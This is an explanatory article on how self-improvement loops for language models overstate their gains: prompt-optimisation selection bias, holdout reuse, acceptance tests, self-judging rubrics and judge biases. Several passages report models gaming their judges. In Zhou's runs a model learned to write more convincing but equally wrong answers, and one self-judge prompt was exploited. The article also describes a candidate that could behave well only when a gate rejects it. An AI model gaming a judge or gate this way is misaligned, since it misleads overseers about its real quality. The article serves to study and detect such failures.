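Hu and Tang ran the loop with Qwen2.5 models on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request (Banking77), and solving the GSM8K word problems. In some runs, they scored every candidate rewrite on 600 held-out questions to measure how good it really was. The first rewrite of the one-sentence instruction often helped, at least on TREC. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they would have replaced, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the model and task.

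They then wrote down five predictions and ran the loop in four settings, with eight seeds per setting. In the table, "excess" is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 questions | Excess, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Excess, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | +13.7 | 17.3 | +24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | +14.0 | 16.6 | +20.4 | 1.3 |
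| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | +1.5 | 19.6 | +3.1 | 4.9 |

Final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. Some of this excess has nothing to do with selection, because 16 questions can simply be easier than average. On TREC, a stricter version of the 7B loop accepted only one change in eight runs and still finished 8.6 points above its held-out accuracy. Subtracting the starting instruction's own excess removes this effect. The average excess late in the runs is then 13.6 points with 16 questions, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. (Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions also removes the bias on average, though a single estimate stays noisy.)

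The prediction that the excess would shrink with more questions did well. It was significant in three settings and narrowly missed in the fourth (p = 0.058). The other four predictions did worse:

- Larger selection sets would produce larger real gains. They did on TREC but not on GSM8K.
- The loop with 16 questions would damage accuracy on Banking77, as it had in earlier runs. It lost only 0.6 points, within the noise, while its selection score rose by 12.5.
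- A statistically calibrated rule for accepting changes would beat the simple rule. It finished 2.1 points behind.
- Choosing a rewrite on half of the questions and confirming it on the other half would also beat the simple rule. It finished 1.6 points behind.

The formula itself was fairly accurate. Hu and Tang extended it to include the acceptance step, took the distribution of true effects from separate pilot runs, and compared its predictions with the results for changes accepted in the first round. With 16 questions, the measured gains from those changes were too high by 9.1 points on average, against a predicted 9.0. With 64 questions, they were too high by 3.2 points, against a predicted 3.8. Predictions for individual settings could be well off, as on Banking77, where the measured gains were too high by 12.9 points, against a predicted 7.0.

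Better models and methods didn't remove the problem. When the newer Qwen3.5-4B started from a competent TREC instruction, the loop with 16 questions recorded an average gain of 14.8 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, an optimiser that uses an instruction's failures to rewrite it and returns the candidate that scores best on a reused validation set. The table compares GEPA's gain in validation score with its real gain.

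| Start and task | Reported, 16 questions | Real, 16 questions | Reported, 256 questions | Real, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence, TREC | +45.0 | +18.5 | +17.0 | +19.0 |
| One sentence, Banking77 | +22.5 | +3.7 | +4.5 | +0.8 |
| GEPA's own best, TREC | +25.0 | +1.6 | +3.0 | +0.8 |
| GEPA's own best, Banking77 | +25.0 | +4.1 | +3.7 | +1.9 |

GEPA's published results use separate test sets, so these figures don't undermine them. They do show that a validation score shouldn't be reported as the gain. The real gains were no smaller with 16 questions than with 256, because scoring each candidate on fewer questions left room for more search. Starting from the one-sentence prompt, GEPA collected 91 candidates with 16 questions and 9 with 256. A small selection set can therefore be a sensible choice.

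### Using the same questions again

The formula assumes new questions in every round, but most systems reuse one set. By the tenth round, nine decisions based on those questions have shaped the current instruction, and the next rewrites build on it. Each new candidate therefore depends on the questions used to judge it, which violates an assumption of ordinary statistical tests.

An experiment in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how choosing attributes using a held-out set can make a useless classifier look accurate. The training and held-out sets each had 10,000 examples, with 10,000 random attributes per example and labels decided by coin toss, so no classifier could be expected to beat 50% accuracy on new data. An analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined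 500 of them into a classifier. It was over 63% accurate on the held-out set because the attributes' slight chance correlations with the held-out labels added up.

In Hu and Tang's loops, reuse also has an opposite effect, which they call lock-in. Suppose luck has raised the current instruction's score by 8 points. A new version without the same luck must then be more than 8 points better to replace it. This hidden threshold blocks some real improvements but also many harmful changes. With 16 questions, changes accepted after the first one overstated their gains by 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 if the questions had been new.

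In one setting, Hu and Tang compared a loop that drew new questions every round with one that didn't. The loop with new questions accepted twice as many changes, but its real gain was smaller (14.4 points against 21.3). The comparison used only three seeds, and the loop with new questions also had fewer usable rewrites to choose from. Still, the result suggests that new questions alone don't solve the problem when most rewrites are harmful.

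#### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

One remedy is to reveal less about the held-out questions. Thresholdout, a method from Dwork and colleagues, lets the analyst use the training set freely but consult the held-out set only through a program. The program compares a candidate's scores on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the held-out set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. With the coin-toss labels, Thresholdout stopped the false accuracy from building up.

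The number of questions Thresholdout can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them count against the budget. But for 100 queries, accuracy within 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 1.4 million held-out examples. The experiment used much looser settings than the proof requires. Thresholdout also needs a second labelled set for comparison, which a loop with 16 labelled questions doesn't have.

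*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. The leaderboard releases a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. This blocks an attack in which a competitor submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. On an ordinary leaderboard, the false advantage from this attack grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of labels. The Ladder's error grows at most in proportion to the cube root of log(k)/n.

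The Ladder works because it reveals little about the test data. If every improvement has to be at least 5 points on a 100-point scale, a score can improve at most 20 times, however many submissions there are. One version automatically sets the margin at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the old one. On 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality competition, this version produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, which had shown little overfitting.

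A loop that tells its proposer only "accepted" or "rejected" resembles a Ladder with a margin of zero. Blum and Hardt suggest that behaviour of this kind may explain why reused test sets often cause less trouble than theory allows. With 16 questions, if a rewrite changes whether the answer is right on 10% of them, one standard error is about 8 points. A margin of that size would make the loop reject real gains that measure less than 8 points.

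### Stricter tests before accepting a change

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) replaces the rule "keep it if the score went up" with a betting game. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and uses only questions where one of the two instructions, old or new, leads to a correct answer and the other doesn't. Wealth grows by half each time the new instruction is right and halves each time the old one is. The loop accepts the change if wealth reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the new instruction is no better, the bets are fair at best, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The test therefore remains valid no matter when it stops.

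Shawn tested this on small Qwen2.5 models with 40 selection questions. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so there was one large improvement to find. The simple rule accepted about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% were false, while PACE accepted only the real improvement. In another experiment with no large improvement available, the simple rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE accepted fewer than one. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy under the simple rule.

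An accepted change counts as "false" if accuracy on 120 separate questions didn't rise, so harmless changes count too. Every change the simple rule accepted for the largest model was false, but the model's accuracy was the same at the end as at the start. PACE's guarantee covers only one decision at a time, so a run that tests 100 useless rewrites could accept about five of them. The guarantee weakens further when the loop reuses its questions.

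The bigger drawback is missed improvements. In Hu and Tang's early runs on TREC, a related betting test with 16 questions accepted nothing, while the simple rule gained 15.8 points. With 64 questions, the betting test gained 16.0 points and the simple rule 17.8. For the two models in the main study, a standard paired test at the 5% level, again with 16 questions, finished 7.4 and 12.3 points behind the simple rule on TREC.

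Hu and Tang's own calibrated rule tries to set the right margin for each situation. If the average rewrite lowers accuracy by an amount m, and the luck is independent between candidates, the best margin for a single decision is

margin = m × e² / s²

where e² is now the full noise in comparing a rewrite with the current instruction. Suppose the average rewrite costs 4 points, the true spread is 5 points, and rewrites change the correctness of 10% of answers. The margin should then be 10 points with 16 questions and 0.6 with 256. On single decisions with fresh questions, a rule of this kind turned an average loss of 0.47 points into a gain of 0.28. Over whole runs, that advantage disappeared. Lock-in may be the reason, since it already gives the simple rule a margin.

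#### Counting every possible history

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, present REUSE, a method that guarantees, with 95% probability, that every change accepted during a run is a real improvement. The proposer receives only the loop's decisions to accept or reject each change, so the selection set can influence later candidates only through that list of decisions. The number of possible lists is finite, and REUSE gets its guarantee by dividing its permitted error among all of them.

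With four candidates per round, a loop that has accepted three changes by round 50 has about 1.2 million possible histories. The next candidate then gets an error allowance of about 2 × 10⁻¹³. If half of that goes to the test, the candidate has to win on at least 44 questions and lose on none, which is impossible with a selection set of 16 questions.

Sun and colleagues used much larger sets. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that predicts forest type from map data. The table shows results from 30 runs with 2,000 selection items. Gains and overstatements are in points, measured against 50,000 held-out items.

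| Rule | Real gain | Accepted per run | False, all runs | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 0.43 |
| Paired test at 5%, as in PACE | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Paired test, error split evenly over the run | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.05 |

REUSE made no false promotions and the simple rule made 75, but both ended with the same real gain. With 10,000 items, all four rules finished within 0.4 points of each other. The main benefit of the stricter tests here is a trustworthy record of changes, which matters if each change must pass a safety review or is expensive to install.

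It is puzzling that REUSE accepted more than twice as many changes as the evenly split test, because with eight candidates per round its formula sets a stricter threshold for every change after the first. Sun and colleagues allow a variant that uses separate labelled data to pick one candidate before the test. That would make the threshold considerably less strict, but the extra labels would then account for part of REUSE's lead.

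### A falling true score without any noise

More questions and stricter tests make the loop less likely to keep a change that scored better by luck, but they don't help if the score leaves something out. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that a loop can then get worse with every accepted step, even when it measures its score perfectly.

In their example, the starting program solves all ten tasks correctly but exceeds the test's time limit on every one. Each new version solves one more task within the limit and fails one more task completely.

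| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Score | True number solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that accepts exactly the changes that raise the score would accept all five steps. The score rises from 0 to 5 while the number of tasks actually solved falls from 10 to 5. The same construction works for any even number of tasks.

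The proof shows that this can happen but not how often, though the conditions for it are common. Many of the experiments described earlier limited answers to about 3,000 tokens, and a loop under such a limit raises its score by favouring short answers, even if it gets worse at problems that need long ones. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger limit, which would immediately expose the loss in their example. An acceptance test such as REUSE would not detect it, because each step does improve the score being checked.

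They also prove a more general limit, that no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else if candidate programs can run the gate themselves. A candidate could run the gate on itself, then behave badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. A time limit shorter than the gate's own running time prevents this, but not the slow decline.

### Picking the best of N answers

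The same arithmetic applies when a model writes N answers to one question and a noisy score picks the best. In the earlier example with 16 selection questions, going from four candidates to 16 raises the winner's real lead from 1.5 to 2.5 points and the overstatement from 5.1 to 8.7 points. When the noise is purely random, as it is here, adding candidates still helps a little but makes the winning score less reliable.

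The true quality can also fall as N grows. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes when this happens in terms of how often the answers at each score rank are right. Only the order of the scores matters, so rescaling them changes nothing. As N increases, the winner comes from higher in the ranking, so the result depends on how often the top-ranked answers are right.

Suppose answers in the bottom 90% of scores are right half the time, and those in the next 9% are right 80% of the time. The top 1% are right only 20% of the time, because they contain something that fools the scorer. The chance that all N answers fall below the top 1% is 0.99ᴺ, and the chance that all fall in the bottom 90% is 0.9ᴺ. This gives the accuracy of the winner:

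| Answers to choose from | Accuracy of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 20 | 65% |
| 100 | 42% |

This scorer would look useful in a test with 20 answers, and the damage would appear only with more answers. Such systematic errors are a particular risk when the scorer is another language model.

Hu and Tang measured the effect of random noise alone with MIPROv2, an optimiser that writes 16 candidate instructions and searches for the best one by validation score. They ran it with 16 and with 256 validation questions on almost the same candidates, so the difference in results comes from how the optimiser scored and searched them. On TREC, the chosen instruction raised held-out accuracy by 5.8 points with 16 questions and by 11.4 with 256, and the larger set did better in all five pairs of runs. The reported gains in validation score were nearly the same, at 11.2 and 12.1 points.

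On Banking77, the instructions chosen with 16 questions were 1.6 points worse than the starting one, although they scored 5 points higher in validation. In three of the ten runs with 16 questions, six to nine candidates tied for first place, and MIPROv2 kept the earliest, which was the starting instruction.

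## Open-ended tasks graded by the model itself

Majority voting needs answers that match. Eight samples that end in a number can produce a winner, but eight replies to a patient's question will almost certainly all be worded differently, so each gets one vote. The same is true of essays, translations and research reports. A program could group the replies by their main recommendation, but replies in the same group can still give different warnings, and a missing warning may matter more than the recommendation.

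*Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces exact matching with similarity. A small language model turns each of 64 responses into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and each response is scored by its average similarity to the others. The main model then trains to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest. The paper compares this method with self-judging, in which the model rates its own responses on a five-point scale and trains to prefer the highest-rated one.

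The comparison covered six small Llama and Qwen models on translation and summarisation, with 33 usable combinations of model and dataset. Self-judging lowered word overlap with reference texts in 21 of the 33, while similarity voting raised it in 32. The worst case was Llama-8B on news summaries, where self-judging cut the score from 20.7 to 0.1. But Qwen-7B, one of the larger models, improved with self-judging on five of its six datasets.

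Similarity voting still favours the typical response, so if most samples leave out the same thing, the winning response will too. *SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman in late pregnancy with a persistent headache. Many replies might suggest rest and fluids, which is reasonable but incomplete, because the headache can be a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication. The best reply tells her to get checked the same day.

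### A rubric that changes during training

SERPO replaces the vote with a rubric, a list of separate criteria such as "recommends a same-day assessment". It uses three copies of one model. One copy answers questions and learns, while the other two keep their starting weights. Of those, one writes the criteria and the other judges whether a response meets them. The loop has no reference answers, human feedback or stronger model. For each question, it works like this:

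1. The rubric writer reads the question, but no responses, and writes three to eight criteria. Some describe what a good response must include and others describe harmful mistakes.
2. The main model writes eight responses.
3. The judge checks every response against every criterion. It writes a short explanation and then "true" or "false". If it gives "true" a probability of 0.6 and "false" 0.2, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. For a harmful mistake, the score is 1 minus that number.
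4. The program averages each response's scores and stores three responses as Good, Normal and Bad. It picks the three that maximise the product of the gaps between them. From scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, it would pick 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.
5. On every third visit to the question, the rubric writer reads the stored responses, up to nine of them, and proposes up to five new criteria that explain why some are better than others.
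6. The program reweights the criteria. It deletes any that stay in the least useful quarter for three rounds in a row.
7. The main model trains with GRPO, using the weighted average of the scores as its reward.

The weight of a criterion depends on how well it separates the stored responses:

weight = 4 × variance of its scores × max(0, (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs)

Each pair has two responses from different groups, and the pair agrees if the response from the better group scores higher. Suppose that on one criterion, the three Good responses each score 0.9, the Normal ones 0.5 and the Bad ones 0.1. The variance of the scores is 0.107 and every pair agrees, so the weight is 0.43.

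In the headache example, the first rubric had broad criteria, such as seeing a clinician and checking blood pressure and warning signs. The Good and Normal replies both recommended contacting a clinician, but only the Good one recommended doing so the same day, so the rubric writer put more weight on urgency. Later versions specified checks, such as blood pressure and urine protein, and warning signs, such as disturbed vision.

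The weighting rule is circular, because the judge's own scores decide which responses count as Good. If the judge initially prefers a confident tone, a new criterion that favours confident replies will seem useful. The rule also gives almost no weight to a criterion that every response meets, however important it is. A safety rule that the model always follows could therefore disappear from the rubric, and the reward would not penalise a later lapse until the rubric writer proposed the rule again.

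### Who graded the results

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-9B for 30 passes through the questions in either HealthBench (medical advice) or ResearchQA (scholarly questions). OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then graded new responses to those questions using the benchmarks' official rubrics. Wang and colleagues also tested the models on two other judged benchmarks and two multiple-choice ones. For comparison, they trained the same models with a larger Qwen judge and the official rubrics. The table shows gains in points over the starting model.

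| Test | Graded by | 4B, SERPO | 4B, official rubric | 9B, SERPO | 9B, official rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (in training) | GPT-5.1 | +17.5 | +23.8 | +20.6 | +23.7 |
| ResearchQA (in training) | GPT-5.1 | +20.3 | +25.4 | +14.6 | +21.6 |
| LLMEval-Med | GPT-5.1 | +2.7 | +0.4 | +4.9 | +3.6 |
| RaR-Science | GPT-5.1 | +0.8 | 0.0 | +2.1 | +0.6 |
| MedQA | Answer key | +0.9 | −0.2 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
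| GPQA | Answer key | +6.1 | +4.3 | +2.0 | −0.6 |

The grader was independent in that it came from a different company than the Qwen judge, the loop had no access to its grades or rubrics, and its grades did not influence the choice of checkpoint. But it was also a language model, so it could share the Qwen judge's errors, and no humans graded the responses.

The large gains were also measured on the questions used in training. On the two judged benchmarks that the models had not trained on, SERPO gained 0.8 to 4.9 points. Training with the official rubrics transferred even less, so the weak transfer isn't specific to self-written rubrics.

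The HealthBench gains could be real even though the gains on MedQA are small, because a model can learn to recommend a same-day assessment without learning any medicine that would help in a multiple-choice exam. Clinicians could compare the old and new replies to judge whether the advice had improved.

Wang and colleagues also tried a vote over claims, a simpler method that needs no rubric. A frozen copy of the model splits 16 responses into short statements and rewards a response for including those that at least half of the responses support. On the training questions, this method produced 60% to 79% of SERPO's gain.

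### Bias towards length, position and the judge's own writing

The vote over claims also made responses much longer. In the SERPO experiments, the two voting methods increased average response length by 79% to 120% during training. A longer response can mention more rubric items, so a grader may score it higher even if a reader would find it no more useful.

SERPO's responses were 1.38 times as long as the starting model's. Without updates to the rubric, its responses were 2.29 times as long and scored 43.5 on HealthBench, compared with 49.8 for the full method. Wang and colleagues conclude that length doesn't explain the gains. Their results show that length alone isn't enough, but the extra 38% could still account for some of the improvement. A direct test would be to ask the starting model for responses 38% longer and grade those too.

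Position matters when a judge compares two responses. Suppose a judge picks the first response 60% of the time when the two are equally good. If the new model's response always comes first, it will win 60% of comparisons without being any better. Showing each pair in both orders brings its win rate back to 50%. Order had a large effect when Ding shuffled the options of multiple-choice questions.

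Judges can also favour their own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured this on HealthBench, where GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100 and Gemma-4B gave itself nearly 11. Llama models showed no strong self-preference. The bias was comparatively low for criteria that are easier to verify, such as whether a response followed instructions.

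#### Separating self-preference from quality

A model that prefers its own responses may simply be right, because they may be better. Even when they are worse, the judge may choose them because it can't tell, and not because it wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate these explanations by swapping the author:

1. Find questions on which the judge's own response is worse than a competitor's, according to an answer key or a panel of other models.
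2. Measure how often the judge votes for its own response anyway.
3. Replace its response with a third model's response that also lost to the competitor, and measure the votes again.
4. Subtract the second figure from the first. What remains is self-preference.

The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests.

| Judge size (parameters) | Votes for its own worse response | Self-preference after the swap (points) |
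|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The smallest judges were close to guessing and would have voted for a worse response about as often whoever had written it. The larger ones made fewer mistakes, but more of those mistakes, as a share, came from self-preference. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, mostly with models from 2024 or before, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference originally measured. The swap is imperfect for open-ended tasks because two responses that both lost to the competitor can still differ in quality.

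Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference when judges weren't told who had made the selections they were grading. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Hiding the author from the judge is therefore an easy precaution, though a judge might still recognise its own style in a longer text.

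Self-preference doesn't necessarily distort a self-improvement loop. All the candidates come from the same model, so if the judge adds 4 points to each, their ranking and the measured gain between rounds stay the same. The measured gain is overstated when the bonus grows during training because the model has learned what the judge scores highly.

### More convincing, but no more accurate

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured such a change on GSM8K word problems. These have definite answers, so Zhou could run an exact-match check hidden from both the model and the judge. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged them without an answer key. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The figures are post-training results on the 1,319 test questions, averaged over three runs.

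| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the judge | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |

When Zhou rewarded exact matches with the true answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between the judge's scores and the true accuracy barely changed. The inflation therefore came from the judge's reward, not the training algorithm.

Zhou also kept a frozen copy of the starting judge. On a sample of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from afterwards. This increase can't be judge drift, in which a judge becomes more lenient as its weights change, so the answers must have become more convincing. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before and neatly structured, with errors in the arithmetic.

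Zhou deliberately lowered the model's accuracy by making it answer in a fixed format that suppressed its reasoning. When the model could show its working, it got 84% right and the gap was only 8.6 points. A judge can't accept more than 100% of answers, so the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. The risk is therefore greatest on tasks that the model usually gets wrong.

With Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs. In those runs, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy.

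#### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to recompute the answer itself didn't help much, and the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Making it write down its own answer before comparing cut this rate to 1.2%, even though it could see the answer it was grading throughout. The judge could solve 93% of these problems, but seeing an answer first seems to have kept it from using that ability.

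Zhou then used a version of this as the training reward. The judge solves the problem without seeing the answer it is grading, and accepts that answer only if it matches its own. Over three runs it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The better judge prevented a false gain, but accuracy stayed roughly flat.

The method needs a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, answering first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse and an 8-billion-parameter one better. The method also needs answers that can be matched exactly, which rules out essays. SERPO's first rubric is a partial substitute, because the model writes it before seeing any responses. The later criteria lack this protection because they are based on the responses they help grade.

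### When self-judging matched a formal verifier

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) provide the best case for self-judging in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, later renamed *RLSR*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, the kind of number puzzle that He and colleagues also used to test self-checking. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is (7 × 3) − 2. A frozen copy of the model judged each solution from the final expression alone, so a persuasive explanation couldn't affect the judgement.

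Performance rose by about 20% over the starting model, about the same gain as when a program checked the arithmetic instead. Reward and response length also followed similar paths in the two runs.

That result depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. Simonds and colleagues tried four versions, and the model learned to exploit three of them. They could tell which version worked because they had the program to compare it with. Someone training a model to write essays would have no such program, so a rising self-judged score would look the same whether the instructions were good or bad.

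Countdown answers are also unusually easy to check, because they contain everything the judge needs. The judge can check (7 × 3) − 2 by calculating it. A bare "42" in reply to a word problem, as in Zhou's experiment, can only be checked by solving the problem again. Advice and research reports are mostly closer to the word problem, although they often contain individual claims that are easy to check.

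A model can still improve with an imperfect judge, though. On a set of simple integrals, the self-judge wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected about 10% of solutions, and the model still improved. The judge can also be a weaker solver than the model it grades. GPT-4o scored 42% on problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, but a Qwen model rose from 50% to 67% with GPT-4o as its judge. GPT-4o was also much less sensitive to the wording of its instructions.

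### An audit with the same bias

Testing on new questions doesn't remove the judge's bias if the final grader shares it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out how much this matters. Let u be the true quality of a system, and b the amount by which the loop's judge systematically overrates it. The two scores are

loop's score = u + b + noise

audit score = u + λb + other noise

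The number λ (lambda) says how much of the judge's bias the auditor shares. It is 0 for an auditor whose errors are unrelated to the judge's and 1 for the same judge used in the same way. To get the gain, subtract the starting system's audit score from the final system's. If the auditor's own noise averages to zero, what remains is

audited gain = true gain + λ × rise in b

Suppose training raises b by 8 points and λ is 0.5. The audit then overstates the gain by 4 points. If the true gain is 3 points, the measured gain is 11 points in the loop (before any luck from selection) and 7 points in the audit.

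A user sees only the 11 and the 7. Without knowing λ, they can't work out the true gain, because very different values fit the same two numbers:

| λ | Rise in b | True gain | Loop reports | Audit reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | +7 | 11 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 8 | +3 | 11 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 16 | −5 | 11 | 7 |

So an audit that confirms most of the gain is reassuring only if there is separate evidence that λ is small.

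#### Why another company's judge may not help

A judge from another company may not have a λ near zero, and Zhou's results allow a rough estimate. Zhou had several judges grade the Qwen model's wrong answers before and after training. Since none of these answers should be accepted, any rise in acceptance is a rise in bias. Dividing each judge's rise by that of Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training, gives an approximate λ. The percentages come from one of the three runs.

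| Auditor | Wrong answers accepted before | After | Approximate λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 90.6% | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all agree | 43.8% | 55.2% | 0.45 |

Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama shared less of the bias than the larger Qwen model did, though neither's share was close to zero. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that checkers from another family help most. Zhou's explanation for the remaining overlap is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, and an answer that looks right to one tends to look right to the others. After training, all three families accepted 255 wrong answers that they had not all accepted before. Of these, 117 were answers that none of the three had previously accepted.

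Training against all three judges at once made things worse. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a fourth judge, not used in training, rose from 56% to 85%.

These values of λ apply only to this task and these prompts. Chen and colleagues point out that judges from different model families can share a bias, and that two copies of the same model can share less of it when their prompts differ. They also describe an open-ended task in which the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system that evolves its own graders, seemed to write better proofs than a human-designed baseline. Without its own grader on the panel, it scored 4.03 against the baseline's 4.08.

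### What each check can detect

#### Grading old outputs again

The simplest test for judge drift is to keep a fixed set of old outputs and grade them again in each round. Suppose the new outputs score 9 points higher than the first round's outputs did, but the old outputs now score 6 points higher too. Then 6 of the 9 points come from a more lenient judge.

This is worth doing even when the judge's weights are frozen, because its rubric may change. SERPO also rescales its scores so that recent Bad responses average about 0 and recent Good ones about 1. A response that scored 0.8 early in training might score 0.5 later, so you can't tell from the rewards whether the model has improved.

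Regrading old outputs would not have exposed the problem in Zhou's experiment. The judge was frozen, so it would have given the old answers the same grades even while it overrated the new ones.

#### Frozen reference pairs

Human graders' standards drift too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. It uses only pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of voters who said that both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month because people became harder to please. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

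Subtracting the drift measured on other unchanged models over the same period removed most of it, cutting the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A self-improvement loop could correct for drift in the same way by including a few fixed pairs of old answers in every round. It could also have the model choose the better of an old and a new answer instead of giving a mark out of ten.

The study tested human voters, so its figures may not apply to model judges. Comparing new answers with fixed ones corrects only for changes in the judge's standard. New answers that benefit more from a constant bias will still win.

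#### Blind human comparison

People can compare answers from the starting and trained models in random order, without knowing which model wrote which. This is one of the few ways to audit essays or advice, because people may be less likely than another model to make the same errors as the judge. Such comparisons are rare. Among 25 studies of recursive self-improvement with open-ended or mixed tasks, Chen and colleagues found one that relied on human raters alone, 15 that used a mixture of graders, and five that had no audit beyond the tasks used for development.

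People can be persuaded by a convincing mistake even when they don't know who wrote it. Zhou cites earlier work in which people sometimes preferred well-written answers to correct ones, and in which training on human approval taught models to mislead their evaluators. Raters therefore need subject knowledge and time to check the claims. When the budget is limited, a few human labels can also help correct a model judge's scores.

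#### Length control

To test whether a gain came from longer answers, researchers can compare answers of similar length or ask the starting model to write as much as the trained one. This takes little effort and would settle the question for SERPO, where it is still open. It would have missed the problem with Zhou's Qwen model, whose convincing wrong answers became shorter. In the three Gemma runs with inflated scores, however, answers became longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%.

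#### Tests that don't depend on a judge

Parts of an open-ended task often have definite answers. A program can check whether the sources cited in a report exist, whether its code runs and whether its totals add up. Evaluators can also mix in questions with known answers and hide those answers from the loop, as Zhou did. Style doesn't affect these tests, so they are the best way to find out whether a judge can be trusted on the properties they cover.

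Executable tests can also contradict a judge's verdict on the whole system. Chen and colleagues describe MASS, in which one model acts as the agent, the evaluator and the optimiser. Its scores from model judges rose, while its results on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat. The tests may not have measured what had improved, since a reply can become clearer or more considerate in ways no program can detect.

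## How many labelled items an audit needs, and how often studies run one

Known answers are the best protection against a biased judge, but they cost money, especially when an expert has to write them. A cheaper idea is to measure how often the model contradicts itself. A model that does so often is probably often wrong, so its rate of contradiction might indicate its error rate.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

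In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same image classifier twice on the same pictures, changing only random choices such as the starting weights. They then counted how often the two copies disagreed on new, unlabelled pictures. The disagreement rate was a surprisingly good estimate of the true error rate, which was typically between 1 and 1.3 times as high.

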